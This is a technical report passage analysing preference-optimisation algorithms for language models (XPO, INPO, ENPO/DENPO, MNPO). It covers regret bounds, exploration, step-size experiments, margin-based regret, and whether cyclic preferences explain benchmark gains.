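Unlike the upper bounds in the previous section, a lower bound on regret can show that training must fail on at least one problem. To prove such a bound, a researcher constructs a problem and shows that an algorithm cannot solve it without a certain amount of data. INPO and iterative DPO both improve language models within three rounds, so either chat training doesn't resemble the constructed problems, or the improvement is small compared with the further improvement these methods fail to achieve.

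### A good response that nobody samples

The known worst-case constructions rely on a good response that the reference policy almost never produces. Suppose a prompt has two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives the better one a probability of $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. At β = 0.0025 this is $e^{-50}$, or about 2 in $10^{22}$. A learner that samples from its own policy will keep comparing the worse response with itself, so the labels will contain no information about which response is better.

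Finding the better response still increases the regularised reward. A policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 50 from the reference policy, so its penalty is 0.0025 × 50 = 0.125 and its regularised reward is 0.875, while the reference policy's is almost zero. The exponential in these results arises because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. As β falls, exponentially rarer responses become worth finding, and the number of samples needed to find them rises exponentially.

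Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove a result of this kind for online DPO in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, which introduced XPO. For any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with only two responses where, with constant probability, every policy the algorithm produces in the first $\frac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds has a regret of at least 1/8. With one comparison per round, that is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and $2.6\times10^{21}$ at β = 0.0025. The same holds for iterative and offline DPO. Fresh samples don't help, because they come from a policy that started at the reference policy and has received no training signal to change it.

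Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, state the limit in terms of coverage. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference policy. To reach a fixed accuracy, online DPO may need a number of labelled responses of order

$$\min\big\{C,\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\},$$

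where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $R_{\max}=1$ and β = 0.0025, the exponential is $e^{400}$. But if $C$ is 500, the lower bound is only about 500 labels, however small β is. Foster and colleagues interpret $C$ as the number of responses one must draw from the reference policy before a high reward turns up by chance. Weak regularisation therefore isn't enough to produce the worst case. The reference policy must also be very bad at producing the responses that the optimum favours.

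### What optimism adds, and what it costs

XPO deals with hidden responses by adding one term to the DPO loss. In each round it minimises

$$\text{DPO loss}+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(y'_i),$$

where α sets the strength of the exploration and $y'_i$ is the response that the reference policy supplied in round $i$. The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already produces.

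The KL-regularised solution shows why this amounts to optimism. If $\pi_f$ is the optimal policy for a candidate reward $f$, then

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_f(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}\Big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}[f(y)]-V(f),$$

where $V(f)$ is the best regularised reward that any policy could achieve if $f$ were true. Among the candidates that fit the labels about equally well, the extra term therefore favours the one that promises the largest improvement over the reference policy. In the two-response problem, the labels are compatible with a reward of 0 or 1 for the unseen response. XPO assumes 1 and adopts a policy that almost always gives this response, and the next few labels show whether the assumption was right.

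With linear features, XPO needs at most on the order of $d^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $d$ is the number of features, ε the target regret and δ the failure probability. This bound contains neither $C$ nor an exponential in 1/β. For ten features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it is about 3 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

Foster and colleagues use the number of times an algorithm must sample from a model as a proxy for its running time. They prove that every algorithm in their framework needs at least on the order of $\min\{C,e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$ samples, even if it needs few labels. Deliberate exploration can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but an algorithm still needs many samples to find responses that the base model rarely generates.

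They also prove that changing the training loss is not enough to reach that limit in polynomial time. XPO explores with the policies it trains, and its extra term makes the objective non-convex, so nobody knows whether an algorithm can minimise it in polynomial time, even for a simple class of policies. For that class, no data-efficient algorithm that explores only with its trained policies can run in polynomial time, even if that time can grow polynomially with $C$. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, runs in time polynomial in $C$ by drawing extra responses from the base model during data collection and using them to narrow the search.

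The optimistic term is also less precise in a neural network than in the example. If the data do not contain the good response, gradient descent can only lower the probability of the reference responses it has. The way the network generalises then determines which other responses gain that probability, and most unseen token strings are nonsense.

### INPO's hard problem

Nan and colleagues needed a different construction for INPO, because their assumptions require the policy class to contain almost every exact update the algorithm aims for. Their problem has a single prompt and three responses, A, B and C. Response A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C tie. The reference policy gives B almost all the probability, and A and C only $e^{-1/(4\beta)}$ each.

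As long as INPO draws only B, its loss is the same for every policy, because the log-ratio between B and itself is always zero. The proof then lets the algorithm keep the reference policy, which is one of many tied minimisers. Choosing this one may look like a trick, but gradient descent would do the same, since a constant loss has no gradient. If each round uses $n$ pairs and

$$4n(T+1)\le\delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)},$$

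then with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO never draws A or C in $T$ rounds, and its duality gap never falls below a positive constant.

The proof's constant is $2\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\|\pi^*)$, which shrinks as β falls. At β = 0.0025, the Nash policy answers A about 76% of the time, C 24% and B 0.3%, so the constant is about 0.03. The true gap is much larger if the opponent may use any policy. An opponent that always answers A beats the reference policy every time and incurs a penalty of 0.0025 × 100 = 0.25, so the regret is 0.25 and the gap is 0.5.

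At this β, the exponential in the condition is about $2.7\times10^{43}$. The default INPO run used 200,000 comparisons in each of three rounds, so the left-hand side of the condition is 3.2 million. On the hard problem, the probability that A or C would come up at all in such a run is about $10^{-37}$. For a run of this size and δ = 5%, the proposition applies whenever β is below about 0.014.

Yet the real run improved the model substantially. On the hard problem the policy would not have changed at all, so chat training is a different kind of problem. Eight samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct evidently differ in quality often enough for the model to learn from them. If only 1% of the responses to each prompt were good, about 1,500 of the 20,000 prompts in a round would have at least one good response among the eight. Training on those prompts can also improve the model's responses to the others,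 whereas the hard problem has only one prompt. In the hard problem, INPO also cannot sample any response that is slightly better than B and slightly more like A, so it cannot improve in small steps.

INPO's progress does not show that it comes close to the best achievable policy. A real task could have improvements that are easy to find near the reference policy, and also much better responses that no run has ever sampled. INPO would find the easy improvements and still have a large regret, which a benchmark score wouldn't reveal.

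### How ENPO searches

ENPO adds a second policy, the explorer, whose job is to supply responses on which the learner might be wrong. For an alternative policy π, let $g_\pi(y)=\log\big(\pi_t(y)/\pi(y)\big)$, which measures how the learner $\pi_t$ and the alternative disagree about a response. The explorer is the policy $q$ that, together with some alternative π, maximises

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{t-1}}[g_\pi(y)]-\mathbb E_{y'\sim q}[g_\pi(y')]\big)^2}{\lambda+\sum_{s\le t}\text{average over round }s\text{ of }\big(g_\pi(y)-g_\pi(y')\big)^2}.$$

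The algorithm estimates the first expectation from recent samples. The numerator is large if the explorer's responses would expose a disagreement, and the denominator is large if the pairs collected so far have already tested that disagreement. In INPO's hard problem, every past pair is B against B, so the sum in the denominator is zero and the explorer gains by moving to A or C.

In the next round, each pair contains one response from an earlier version of the learner and one from the explorer. ENPO estimates how often every response collected so far beats the current policy and fits the mirror-descent update to those win rates. It also adds a term that rewards the new policy for giving high probability to the learner's own recent samples. This is the opposite of XPO's extra term, which lowers the probability of familiar responses. Nan and colleagues call ENPO's term pessimistic. It keeps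 each update close to the last policy while the explorer samples riskier responses.

ENPO's $\sqrt T$ regret bound contains no exponential in 1/β, but it requires a finite policy class. The class must contain the reference policy, the Nash policy and the exact update from every policy not already close to the Nash policy. The log-ratio between any two policies in the class must be at most $V/\beta$ for a constant $V$. The algorithm must also find the exact minimiser of its loss and the exact explorer, which means searching over pairs of policies in every round.

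The data requirement is just as demanding. In round $t$, ENPO compares each of the $t(t+1)$ responses collected so far with $t$ samples from the current policy. Round 100 alone takes about a million comparisons, and the first $T$ rounds take about $T^4/4$. The previous section's estimate of $3\times10^{15}$ rounds for β = 0.0025 left out a logarithmic factor in the theorem, which is about 140 at this scale. With that factor and the most favourable values of the other constants, the guarantee beats an untrained model only after about $6\times10^{19}$ rounds, or about $3\times10^{78}$ comparisons.

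That is far beyond the $10^{43}$ at which INPO's lower bound stops applying. The two figures mean different things, since INPO isn't guaranteed to succeed after $10^{43}$ comparisons either. At β = 0.001, the order reverses, with ENPO's guarantee needing about $10^{85}$ comparisons and the exponential in INPO's lower bound reaching about $10^{108}$. Removing the exponential is a theoretical advance, but neither number can explain what happens in a run with 600,000 comparisons.

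### What DENPO keeps of the search

DENPO, the version that trained the language model, replaces the search with a much simpler goal. Its explorer $q$ maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{t-1}(y)}\Big]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi_{t-1}),$$

which has the solution

$$q(y)\propto\pi_{t-1}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{t-1}(y)}\Big)^{1/b}.$$

The explorer is the same as the learner when $b=1$, and moves further in the direction of the learner's last update when $b$ is smaller. DENPO trains the explorer with a DPO loss, where the winner in each pair is the response that gained more probability in that update.

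This explorer extrapolates and does not measure uncertainty. On INPO's hard problem, both responses in every pair would be B, so the explorer would learn nothing, and the stabilising term would only push the learner further towards B. DENPO would get stuck where INPO does, so if it outperforms INPO on a language model, that cannot be evidence that it has solved the problem in the proposition.

### The step-size sweep

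Nan and colleagues ran both methods at four step sizes, with three training runs for each setting. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, with gpt-4o-mini as judge, and Arena-Hard win rates. The untrained model scored 34.83 on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.40 on Arena-Hard.

| Step size | β | INPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DENPO, AlpacaEval 2 | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 53.69 ± 0.38 | 52.03 ± 1.34 | 50.83 ± 1.85 | 50.70 ± 2.08 |
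| 267 | 0.0025 | 52.09 ± 2.59 | 52.56 ± 3.14 | 48.57 ± 2.03 | 53.07 ± 2.22 |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 46.25 ± 2.89 | 57.57 ± 2.86 | 38.70 ± 2.36 | 51.43 ± 3.04 |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 30.24 ± 2.40 | 58.33 ± 1.00 | 17.67 ± 5.39 | 55.10 ± 2.17 |

At the largest step size, INPO finished below the untrained model on all four measures in every run, while DENPO reached its best scores. The difference is far too large to be chance. Nan and colleagues attribute it to stabilisation and active exploration together, but their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two because DENPO adds both.

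The methods also differ in how they make and label pairs. INPO draws eight responses per prompt, runs a tournament among them and keeps the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest reward margins. DENPO draws two candidates, compares each with four samples from the current policy and trains on every prompt. INPO's target log-ratio is half the step size whenever one response beats another. At the largest step size, this target is 533, even for a pair that the reward model barely separates. DENPO's target depends on how many of the four comparisons each candidate wins, so it is close to zero for evenly matched candidates.

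The settings do not isolate the step size either. β stays the same only between the first two rows, where neither method's AlpacaEval 2 score changes by more than about one standard error. Between those rows, the product of β and the step size, which is the weight on the reference policy in each update, doubles from one third to two thirds. After that, β halves whenever the step size doubles, so the product stays constant.

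INPO's failure at large step sizes looks like instability, which the stabilising term should reduce, rather than a failure to find good responses. A learner that cannot find good responses stays near the reference policy and scores about as well as the untrained model. INPO scored much worse than the untrained model, so its policy moved a long way in a bad direction. At the default step size, where INPO is stable, DENPO's explorer brought no gain.

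Two more sets of runs would settle most of this. The first would keep DENPO's stabilising term but draw both candidates from the learner, and the second would keep the explorer but drop the term. If the first still trained well at a step size of 1,067, exploration would have little to do with the result.

### Learning only the best response

Kang offers a different reason why simple methods may do better than theory suggests: the usual regret demands the whole optimal distribution. Kang's narrower criterion, temperature-zero regret, scores only the response that the fitted reward ranks first. If $a^*(x)$ is the truly best response to a prompt and $\hat a(x)$ is the top-ranked one, it equals

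$$\mathbb E_x\big[R(x,a^*(x))-R(x,\hat a(x))\big],$$

where $R$ is the true reward. The learner still collects its data with a randomised policy. Only the evaluation changes.

Under this criterion, a learner's total regret can stop growing if the best response to every prompt beats the runner-up by at least some fixed margin. Once the estimated rewards are accurate enough, the best response ranks first and the regret is exactly zero, even though the estimates keep improving. The probability that noise still puts the wrong response first falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the total regret is bounded.

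Kang proves this for learners that fit a reward model exactly by maximum likelihood. The set of candidate rewards must be compact, the true reward must be in it, and every candidate must have the margin. For $n$ comparisons between responses from the reference policy, the expected regret is at most

$$2\Delta_{\max}N\,e^{-c_0n},\qquad c_0=\frac{\gamma_0^2}{128\,(\log K+2B)^2}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss from a wrong choice, $N$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole set, $K$ is the number of responses shown to the labeller at once, and $B$ bounds the reward after it is centred at zero for each prompt. The crucial constant is $\gamma_0$, the smallest amount by which choosing a wrong top response worsens the fit to the labels. To reach a regret of $\varepsilon$, the learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$,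 rather than $1/\varepsilon$ as in the earlier results on KL-regularised regret.

For greedy online learning, the total regret over any number of rounds is at most

$$\Delta_{\max}\Big(1+\Big\lceil\frac{\log(2N)}{c}\Big\rceil+\frac{1}{e^{c}-1}\Big),$$

where $c$ has the same form as $c_0$ but with a smaller γ, and $N$ changes accordingly. The bound doesn't grow with $T$ at all. Exact online DPO over the matching set of policies gets the same guarantee, because its loss is identical to the reward model's.

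The criterion is relevant to language models even though they sample their answers instead of choosing the top-ranked one. With weak regularisation and a large margin, the optimal policy almost always gives the best response. For example, with a margin of 0.27 and β = 0.0025, the best response dominates unless its probability under the reference policy is below $e^{-108}$.

Kang illustrated the theorems with a small simulation that used six fixed responses, prompts represented by five numbers, and a reward with 25 unknown parameters. The reference policy chose uniformly among the six responses. The online experiment had 50 runs for each value of β (1, 1/2 and 1/3). The regret per round was essentially zero well before round 100, and the cumulative regret curves flattened at about that point.

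The offline experiment repeated the fit on 200 independent datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons. Kang fitted two curves to the logarithm of the average regret between 100 and 1,000 comparisons. Exponential decay described the data better over this range, with an R² of 0.875, compared with 0.656 for decay in proportion to $1/n$. However, both curves already put the regret at around 0.0001 after 100 comparisons, so the comparison concerns only how fast a very small regret shrinks.

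### Testing the margin explanation

The margin is the weakest part of this explanation. It must hold for every reward function the learner considers, but the simulation violates this because its candidates include the zero matrix, which makes all six responses tie. Kang acknowledges this, and also that the numerical optimiser isn't exact.

The problem goes beyond the zero matrix. If two candidate rewards favour different responses to the same prompt, and the first can be changed gradually into the second without leaving the set, then some reward along the way has two responses tied for best. A set whose rewards are all connected in this way can satisfy the margin condition only if they agree on the best response to almost every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn. Neural networks whose weights may take any value within a range form such a set. Kang shows that linear and neural reward models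 can meet the compactness condition, but the margin condition rules out the usual versions of them. The theorems are still informative for sets that consist of separate pieces, such as a finite list of clearly different reward functions.

Even the true reward rarely had a clear margin. Kang's program generated random problems until it found one where the best response led by at least 0.2 for each of 20,000 prompts. It rejected 46 problems and accepted the 47th, which had a minimum lead of 0.27. A language model has far more than six responses to choose from, and almost any good answer has another that differs only by a comma. Kang suggests treating the margin as the gap between meaningfully different responses. That is reasonable, but a proof would then have to group near-identical responses and allow small losses.

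The constant in the online bound is also exponential in $1/\beta$. A greedy policy can make a response $e^{2B/\beta}$ times less likely than the reference policy does, so a labeller who sees $K$ responses at once may see an informative combination $e^{2KB/\beta}$ times less often. The proof squares this factor, so the bound grows like $e^{4KB/\beta}$. For pairs ($K = 2$) and $B = 0.5$, the smallest $B$ possible when rewards span a range of 1, this is 55 at β = 1 and about $10^{695}$ at β = 0.0025. The bound does not grow with $T$, but the second value is even larger than the $e^{400}$ in the logarithmic bound for general preferences.

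The offline bound contains no β, but rare responses are as much of a problem here as in the lower bounds. If the reference policy gives the best response once in 10,000 samples, and one candidate reward is wrong only about this response, then only about 1 pair in 5,000 can expose the error, and $\gamma_0$ is at most about 0.0001. With a million candidate rewards and $\Delta_{\max}=1$, the theorem guarantees a regret of 0.01 only with about 800 billion comparisons.

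Kang trained no language model, so the account remains a hypothesis about language models. Ranking the best response first may still be much easier than recovering a distribution. But the theorems cover both reward-based training and DPO, so they could explain why those methods work but not why INPO would beat them.

### Where exploration has helped

The experiments on language models give deliberate exploration only modest support. In what they call a proof-of-concept experiment, Xie and colleagues found that XPO matched several DPO variants that explored passively or by rules of thumb, while using significantly less preference data. In 2026, Nan and colleagues found that XPO scored below INPO, which has no exploration term, on chat benchmarks. The baselines differ, so the two results are compatible, but the second makes it unlikely that hidden responses were the main obstacle on those benchmarks.

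The timing of DENPO's gains gives more support to exploration as the explanation. At its best setting, DENPO was behind INPO on both AlpacaEval 2 measures after the first round, when its explorer was still the reference policy and no exploration had taken place. DENPO overtook INPO in the second round, with leads of 4.4 points under gpt-4o-mini and 1.7 under gpt-4-turbo, though only 0.7 on Arena-Hard. Exploration could produce this pattern by supplying more useful pairs, but so could a larger step size whose benefits build up once the stabilising term keeps training on course.

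In theory, exploration should help most when good responses are rare but easy to recognise. Foster and colleagues have in mind mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can confirm an answer that the model seldom produces. Most chat prompts have many acceptable answers, and an instruction-tuned model gives them often, so large benefits are less likely there.

They also show that, under additional assumptions, an algorithm that explores step by step within a response depends on coverage of single tokens rather than whole responses. In the earlier example of a policy that makes every token about 5% more likely, the relevant ratio would then be only about 1.05.

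### Checks for a real training run

A developer can look for hidden responses by sampling from the base model many times. For each of several hundred prompts, the developer draws 1,000 responses, scores them with the preference oracle used in training, and records how the best score rises with the number of draws. With 500 prompts, this takes 500,000 responses, about as many as an INPO run generates. If a prompt yields no good response in 1,000 draws, the probability of a good one is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But a complete search for responses as rare as those in the lower bounds is impossible.

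The same samples give a lower limit on the trained policy's regret. Picking the best of $n$ responses from the reference policy is itself a policy, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\log n$. Let $w$ be its win rate against the trained policy, according to the training oracle. The trained policy's regret in the preference game is then at least

$$w-\tfrac12-\beta\log n.$$

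For $n$ = 1,000 and β = 0.0025, the last term is 0.017. If the best of 1,000 wins 60% of the comparisons, the regret is at least 0.083. The cause would probably be poor optimisation or too few labels rather than a hidden response, because a run that generates 480,000 responses should include many one-in-a-thousand responses. If the best of 1,000 usually loses, training has already improved the model beyond what such sampling can find. An independent judge should check the selected responses, since the highest score among 1,000 may reflect an error in the reward model.

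To find good responses that sampling misses, the developer can ask experts or a stronger model for better answers and check whether the oracle prefers them. An outside answer's probability under the reference policy is easy to misread, because even a typical long answer has a tiny probability. If each token has a probability of 0.6, a 400-token answer has a probability of about $e^{-204}$. In the hard problems, the good responses are rare even when their probabilities are added together. A fairer test compares the outside answer's log-probability per token with that of the model's own samples, and then checks whether those samples ever use the same approach.

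Reward margins need a separate estimate. One way to get it is to score each prompt's leading candidates, limited to those that differ in substance, with several reward models trained on different subsets of the labels. If the leader changes between reward models, the data are not yet enough to identify a best response. Direct comparisons can confirm small margins, but they need many labels. A reward lead of 0.27 means a win rate of 56.7%, which takes about 200 labels to distinguish from a tie, while a lead of 0.05 takes about 6,000. The distribution of leads across prompts is more informative than the average lead, because Kang's theorems depend on the smallest one.

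The most direct check is to add exploration to a run and leave everything else unchanged, including β, step size, loss, number of labels and pair filtering. The work of Foster and colleagues suggests changing the data collection first, by generating many responses from the base model and using the labels on those about which the current reward models disagree. A control run should use the same number of labels on randomly chosen responses from the same pool, to separate the benefit of choosing informative responses from that of having a larger pool. Besides the win rate, the developer should record how often a response that the original procedure would rarely have produced wins its comparison. If such wins are common and the final score rises, coverage was limiting the original run, but if the score stays flat despite them, the oracle may be rewarding novelty that the benchmark's judge doesn't.

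## Checking whether cyclic preferences are doing the work

Most papers on preference games start from the argument that people disagree and their preferences can form cycles, which a game can represent but a scalar reward cannot. Wu, Huang and colleagues also use this argument to explain their results, crediting MNPO's higher scores partly to its handling of non-transitive preferences. That explanation holds only if the training labels contain cycles and handling them well raises the benchmark score.

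### What the equilibrium guarantees

In the game without a KL penalty, no policy beats the Nash policy more than half the time. With the penalty, an opponent may win more than half the time if it is further from the reference policy than the Nash policy is. At β = 0.0025, an opponent whose KL divergence from the reference policy exceeds the Nash policy's by 20 can win at most 55% of comparisons.

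Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, supplies a second guarantee. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. When there is none, the natural substitute is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside the group. In a three-response cycle, the Smith set is the whole cycle. A method is Smith-consistent if it only ever gives responses from the Smith set. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games whose payoff is some function Ψ of the preference probability $t$. They assume that no two responses tie and that Ψ is continuous at one half. The unregularised game is then Smith-consistent exactly when

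$$\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for all } t,\qquad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for } t<\tfrac12.$$

The usual payoff, $\Psi(t)=t$, meets both conditions. So does the log-odds, $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, which has no upper limit. A game can therefore handle cycles without bounded payoffs, and the two explanations are separate.

Smith consistency can matter even when preferences contain no cycles. Suppose that 51% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another 48% rank them B, C, A, and the last 1% rank them C, B, A. A beats each of the others with 51% of the vote, so the equilibrium policy always chooses A. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of each pair instead puts B first, because B beats C with 99% of the vote and so wins the most comparisons overall.

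However, the reward-based choice does better on a typical benchmark. Against an opponent that gives the three responses equally often, B wins 66% of comparisons and A wins 51%. Smith consistency protects a policy from its worst opponent, but here it lowers the win rate against an ordinary opponent by 15 percentage points.

A third guarantee concerns how satisfied users are. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the average utility users would get from the best policy to the average they get from the trained one. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, analyses users who each follow their own Bradley-Terry model. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(b(u_A-u_B))$, where $b$ measures how closely choices follow utility. For large $b$, the equilibrium's distortion is at most about $b/2$, and no method that learns only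 from comparisons can guarantee less. Standard reward-based training and DPO have a distortion of at least about $b$. With a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion of these two methods can grow exponentially in $b$ or without bound, depending on which pairs the labellers see.

The factor of $b/2$ arises because comparisons carry little information about how much people care. Suppose $b=10$, a tenth of users value response A at 1 and B at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.025. B wins 50.6% of the comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always answers B. This gives an average utility of 0.0225, whereas always answering A would give 0.1. Reward maximisation also chooses B, because with only two responses both methods choose the one that wins most comparisons.

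The equilibrium of the unregularised game can ignore minority preferences, which counts against these guarantees. If 51% of people prefer A to B, the equilibrium answers A every time, whereas a preference-matching policy would answer A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, preference matching means giving each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. Shi and colleagues consider changing the payoff so that a target policy such as this one becomes the equilibrium. Their payoffs are constant when a response is compared with itself and otherwise depend smoothly on the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities. They prove that no such payoff makes the target policy the unique equilibrium for every possible target, unless the payoff may also depend on the total number of responses, which nobody knows for a language model.

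Reward maximisation with a KL penalty matches preferences in one case, when β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform, because its solution is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. The impossibility theorem covers games without a penalty, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, this case weakens the claim that a game is inherently better at representing disagreement.

All these properties concern populations or worst-case opponents. The experiments behind the published gains used one labeller and one judge at a time, and the judge compared each policy with a single fixed opponent. Even if a game-trained policy had much lower distortion, the benchmark could not measure it.

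### How often preferences really cycle

Counting cycles in labelled data overstates how common cyclic preferences are, because labels are noisy. If three responses are equally good and a labeller decides each pair by a coin toss, the labels form a cycle a quarter of the time. Noise produces cycles even when the responses differ clearly in quality. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, and A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, then A beats C 84.5% of the time. Single labels for the three pairs still form a cycle in 15% of cases.

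The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A–B–C–A and its reverse are equally likely, whatever the rewards. A real cycle runs mostly in one direction and reappears when the labeller judges the same pairs again. To detect one, a researcher needs about 100 labels for each pair, or 300 for the triple, if the test is to distinguish a 60% preference from a tie at two standard errors.

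Zhang and colleagues cite two early studies, by Kenneth May in 1954 and Amos Tversky in 1969, as evidence that people's preferences are not always transitive. May asked 62 students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and each had a different strength. Seventeen students gave circular answers, all in the same direction. As a group, the students preferred the first partner to the second by 39 to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29.

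These numbers are strong evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, seventeen cycles would all run the same way about once in 65,000 times. The first two majorities would also imply that about 95% of students prefer the first partner to the third, but only 29 of the 62 did.

The evidence for a cycle is much weaker. A majority of 33 to 29 is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. If every student had answered each question independently, with probabilities equal to the group's percentages, about 19 would have given circular answers in the observed direction and one in the opposite direction. So the seventeen students may not have held stable circular preferences. A scalar reward can fit people's choices badly even when no cycle exists.

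Tversky's design handles noise better, since he presented each pair of gambles 20 times. But he chose eight of 18 candidates for the main experiment because they had already shown signs of intransitive choice, so his study can show that some people choose intransitively but not how common such people are.

Disagreement between people does not automatically produce large cycles. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that if everyone ranks the responses at random, the pooled preferences almost never fit a Bradley-Terry model. Yet with three responses and many such people, the majority preference forms a cycle in only about 9% of populations. The majorities in those cycles would also be small, typically about 51% among 1,000 people, so a policy that handled the cycles perfectly would gain very little.

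*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues, found that language-model judges in the AlpacaEval setting made non-transitive judgements often enough for the ranking of models to depend on which model served as the fixed opponent. When a tournament between all the models replaced the fixed opponent, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The improvement is small, and part of it could come from the extra comparisons, which also reduce noise.

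Policies can beat one another in a cycle even when their responses have a consistent ranking. Suppose three policies each have three equally likely answers to a prompt. A reward model scores the first policy's answers 2, 4 and 9, the second's 1, 6 and 8, and the third's 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second in five of the nine possible comparisons, and the second beats the third, and the third the first, by the same margin. The scores still rank all nine answers consistently, and a policy that always gave the answer scoring 9 would never lose to any of the three.

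Position bias creates false cycles too. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first when a decision is close, then showing it A before B, B before C and C before A produces a cycle among three equal answers. Pairwise preference models have the same problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, report that these models' outputs stay highly asymmetric even when developers shuffle the order of responses in the training data. Several pairwise models in use therefore do not satisfy $P(y\succ y')+P(y'\succ y)=1$, and Shi and colleagues warn that a policy trained on such a model may lose Smith consistency. Developers can restore the identity by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results, and auditors should do this before counting cycles.

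### Tests on data that do contain cycles

Where cycles are known to exist, methods that can represent them do better. Swamy and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which is a different method from SPPO. SPO samples several attempts at a task from one policy and rewards each by the share of the others it beats. On simulated control tasks, it learned from less data than methods with a reward model and remained reliable when the preferences were intransitive. This is good evidence that self-play can handle cycles, but we can't infer from these tasks how often chat preferences cycle.

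The General Preference Model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tests the labeller itself. It replaces the single score with a vector for each response. In the simplest version, each vector has two coordinates, $(a_i,b_i)$, and the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

$$s_{ij}=a_i b_j-b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, so the model cannot have position bias. If $b$ is the same constant for every response, $s_{ij}$ reduces to a difference in scores and the model becomes the Bradley-Terry model. If three responses have vectors of length 1.6 pointing 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next about 90% of the time, which is the cycle from the start of this report. With enough dimensions, the vectors can represent any pattern of preferences. The model also runs only once per response, whereas a conventional pairwise model must run on every pair.

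On a dataset of cyclic preferences, the vector model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing. The vector model also beat Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Cycles probably don't explain the second result, because RewardBench typically has one good and one bad answer to each prompt, and a single pair cannot form a cycle. The vector model may have done better there because it is more flexible and so learns ordinary differences in quality better.

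The same caution applies to an argument by Zhang and colleagues, who note that Bradley-Terry reward models reach about 70% accuracy and that pairwise models clearly outperform them. A pairwise model reads both responses together and can check one against the other, and that alone could make it more accurate, even if every preference were transitive.

### Inspecting the training labels

The quickest way to test whether cyclic preferences explain an experiment's gains is to check which oracle labelled the training pairs. The policy learns about human preferences only through those labels, and a scalar reward model cannot represent cycles, even if the human preferences it was trained on were cyclic.

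| Experiment | Source of training labels | Can the labels cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| INPO, DENPO and XPO, run by Nan and colleagues | Skywork reward model | no |
| MNPO with past checkpoints | ArmoRM reward model | no |
| MNPO with several reward models | ArmoRM, Skywork or Athene, one for each policy | not for any one policy |
| INPO, original experiments | Bradley-Terry reward model | no |
| INPO, original experiments | pairwise model | yes |
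| SPPO, run by Zhang and colleagues | pairwise model | yes |
| DNO | GPT-4-Turbo | only if it compares responses directly |

Nan and colleagues motivate their method with non-transitive preferences, but with Skywork's labels, cycles cannot explain INPO's lead over XPO or DENPO's lead over INPO. Cycles cannot explain MNPO's gains either, contrary to Wu, Huang and colleagues' interpretation. The version of MNPO with several reward models comes closest to a real conflict of preferences, since a majority vote among three reward models could cycle. But each policy learns from the labels of its own reward model, so no policy trains on that vote.

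The labels for DNO could contain cycles if GPT-4-Turbo compared responses two at a time, but the practical algorithm would discard most cycles because it trains only on pairs with a large margin. In a three-way cycle, every response has one win and one loss, so all three have the same win rate.

SPPO also used a small pairwise model, PairRM, so cycles remain possible there. Nobody can tell from the win rates whether any occurred. A researcher would have to check the labels within individual triples, with each pair in both orders.

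The original INPO experiments allow a more direct test because they used both a reward model and a pairwise preference model as labellers. If the game's advantage came from cycles, it should have disappeared with the reward model, whose scores cannot produce cyclic preferences. But with the reward model, INPO still led iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 14.1 and 8.2 with the pairwise model.

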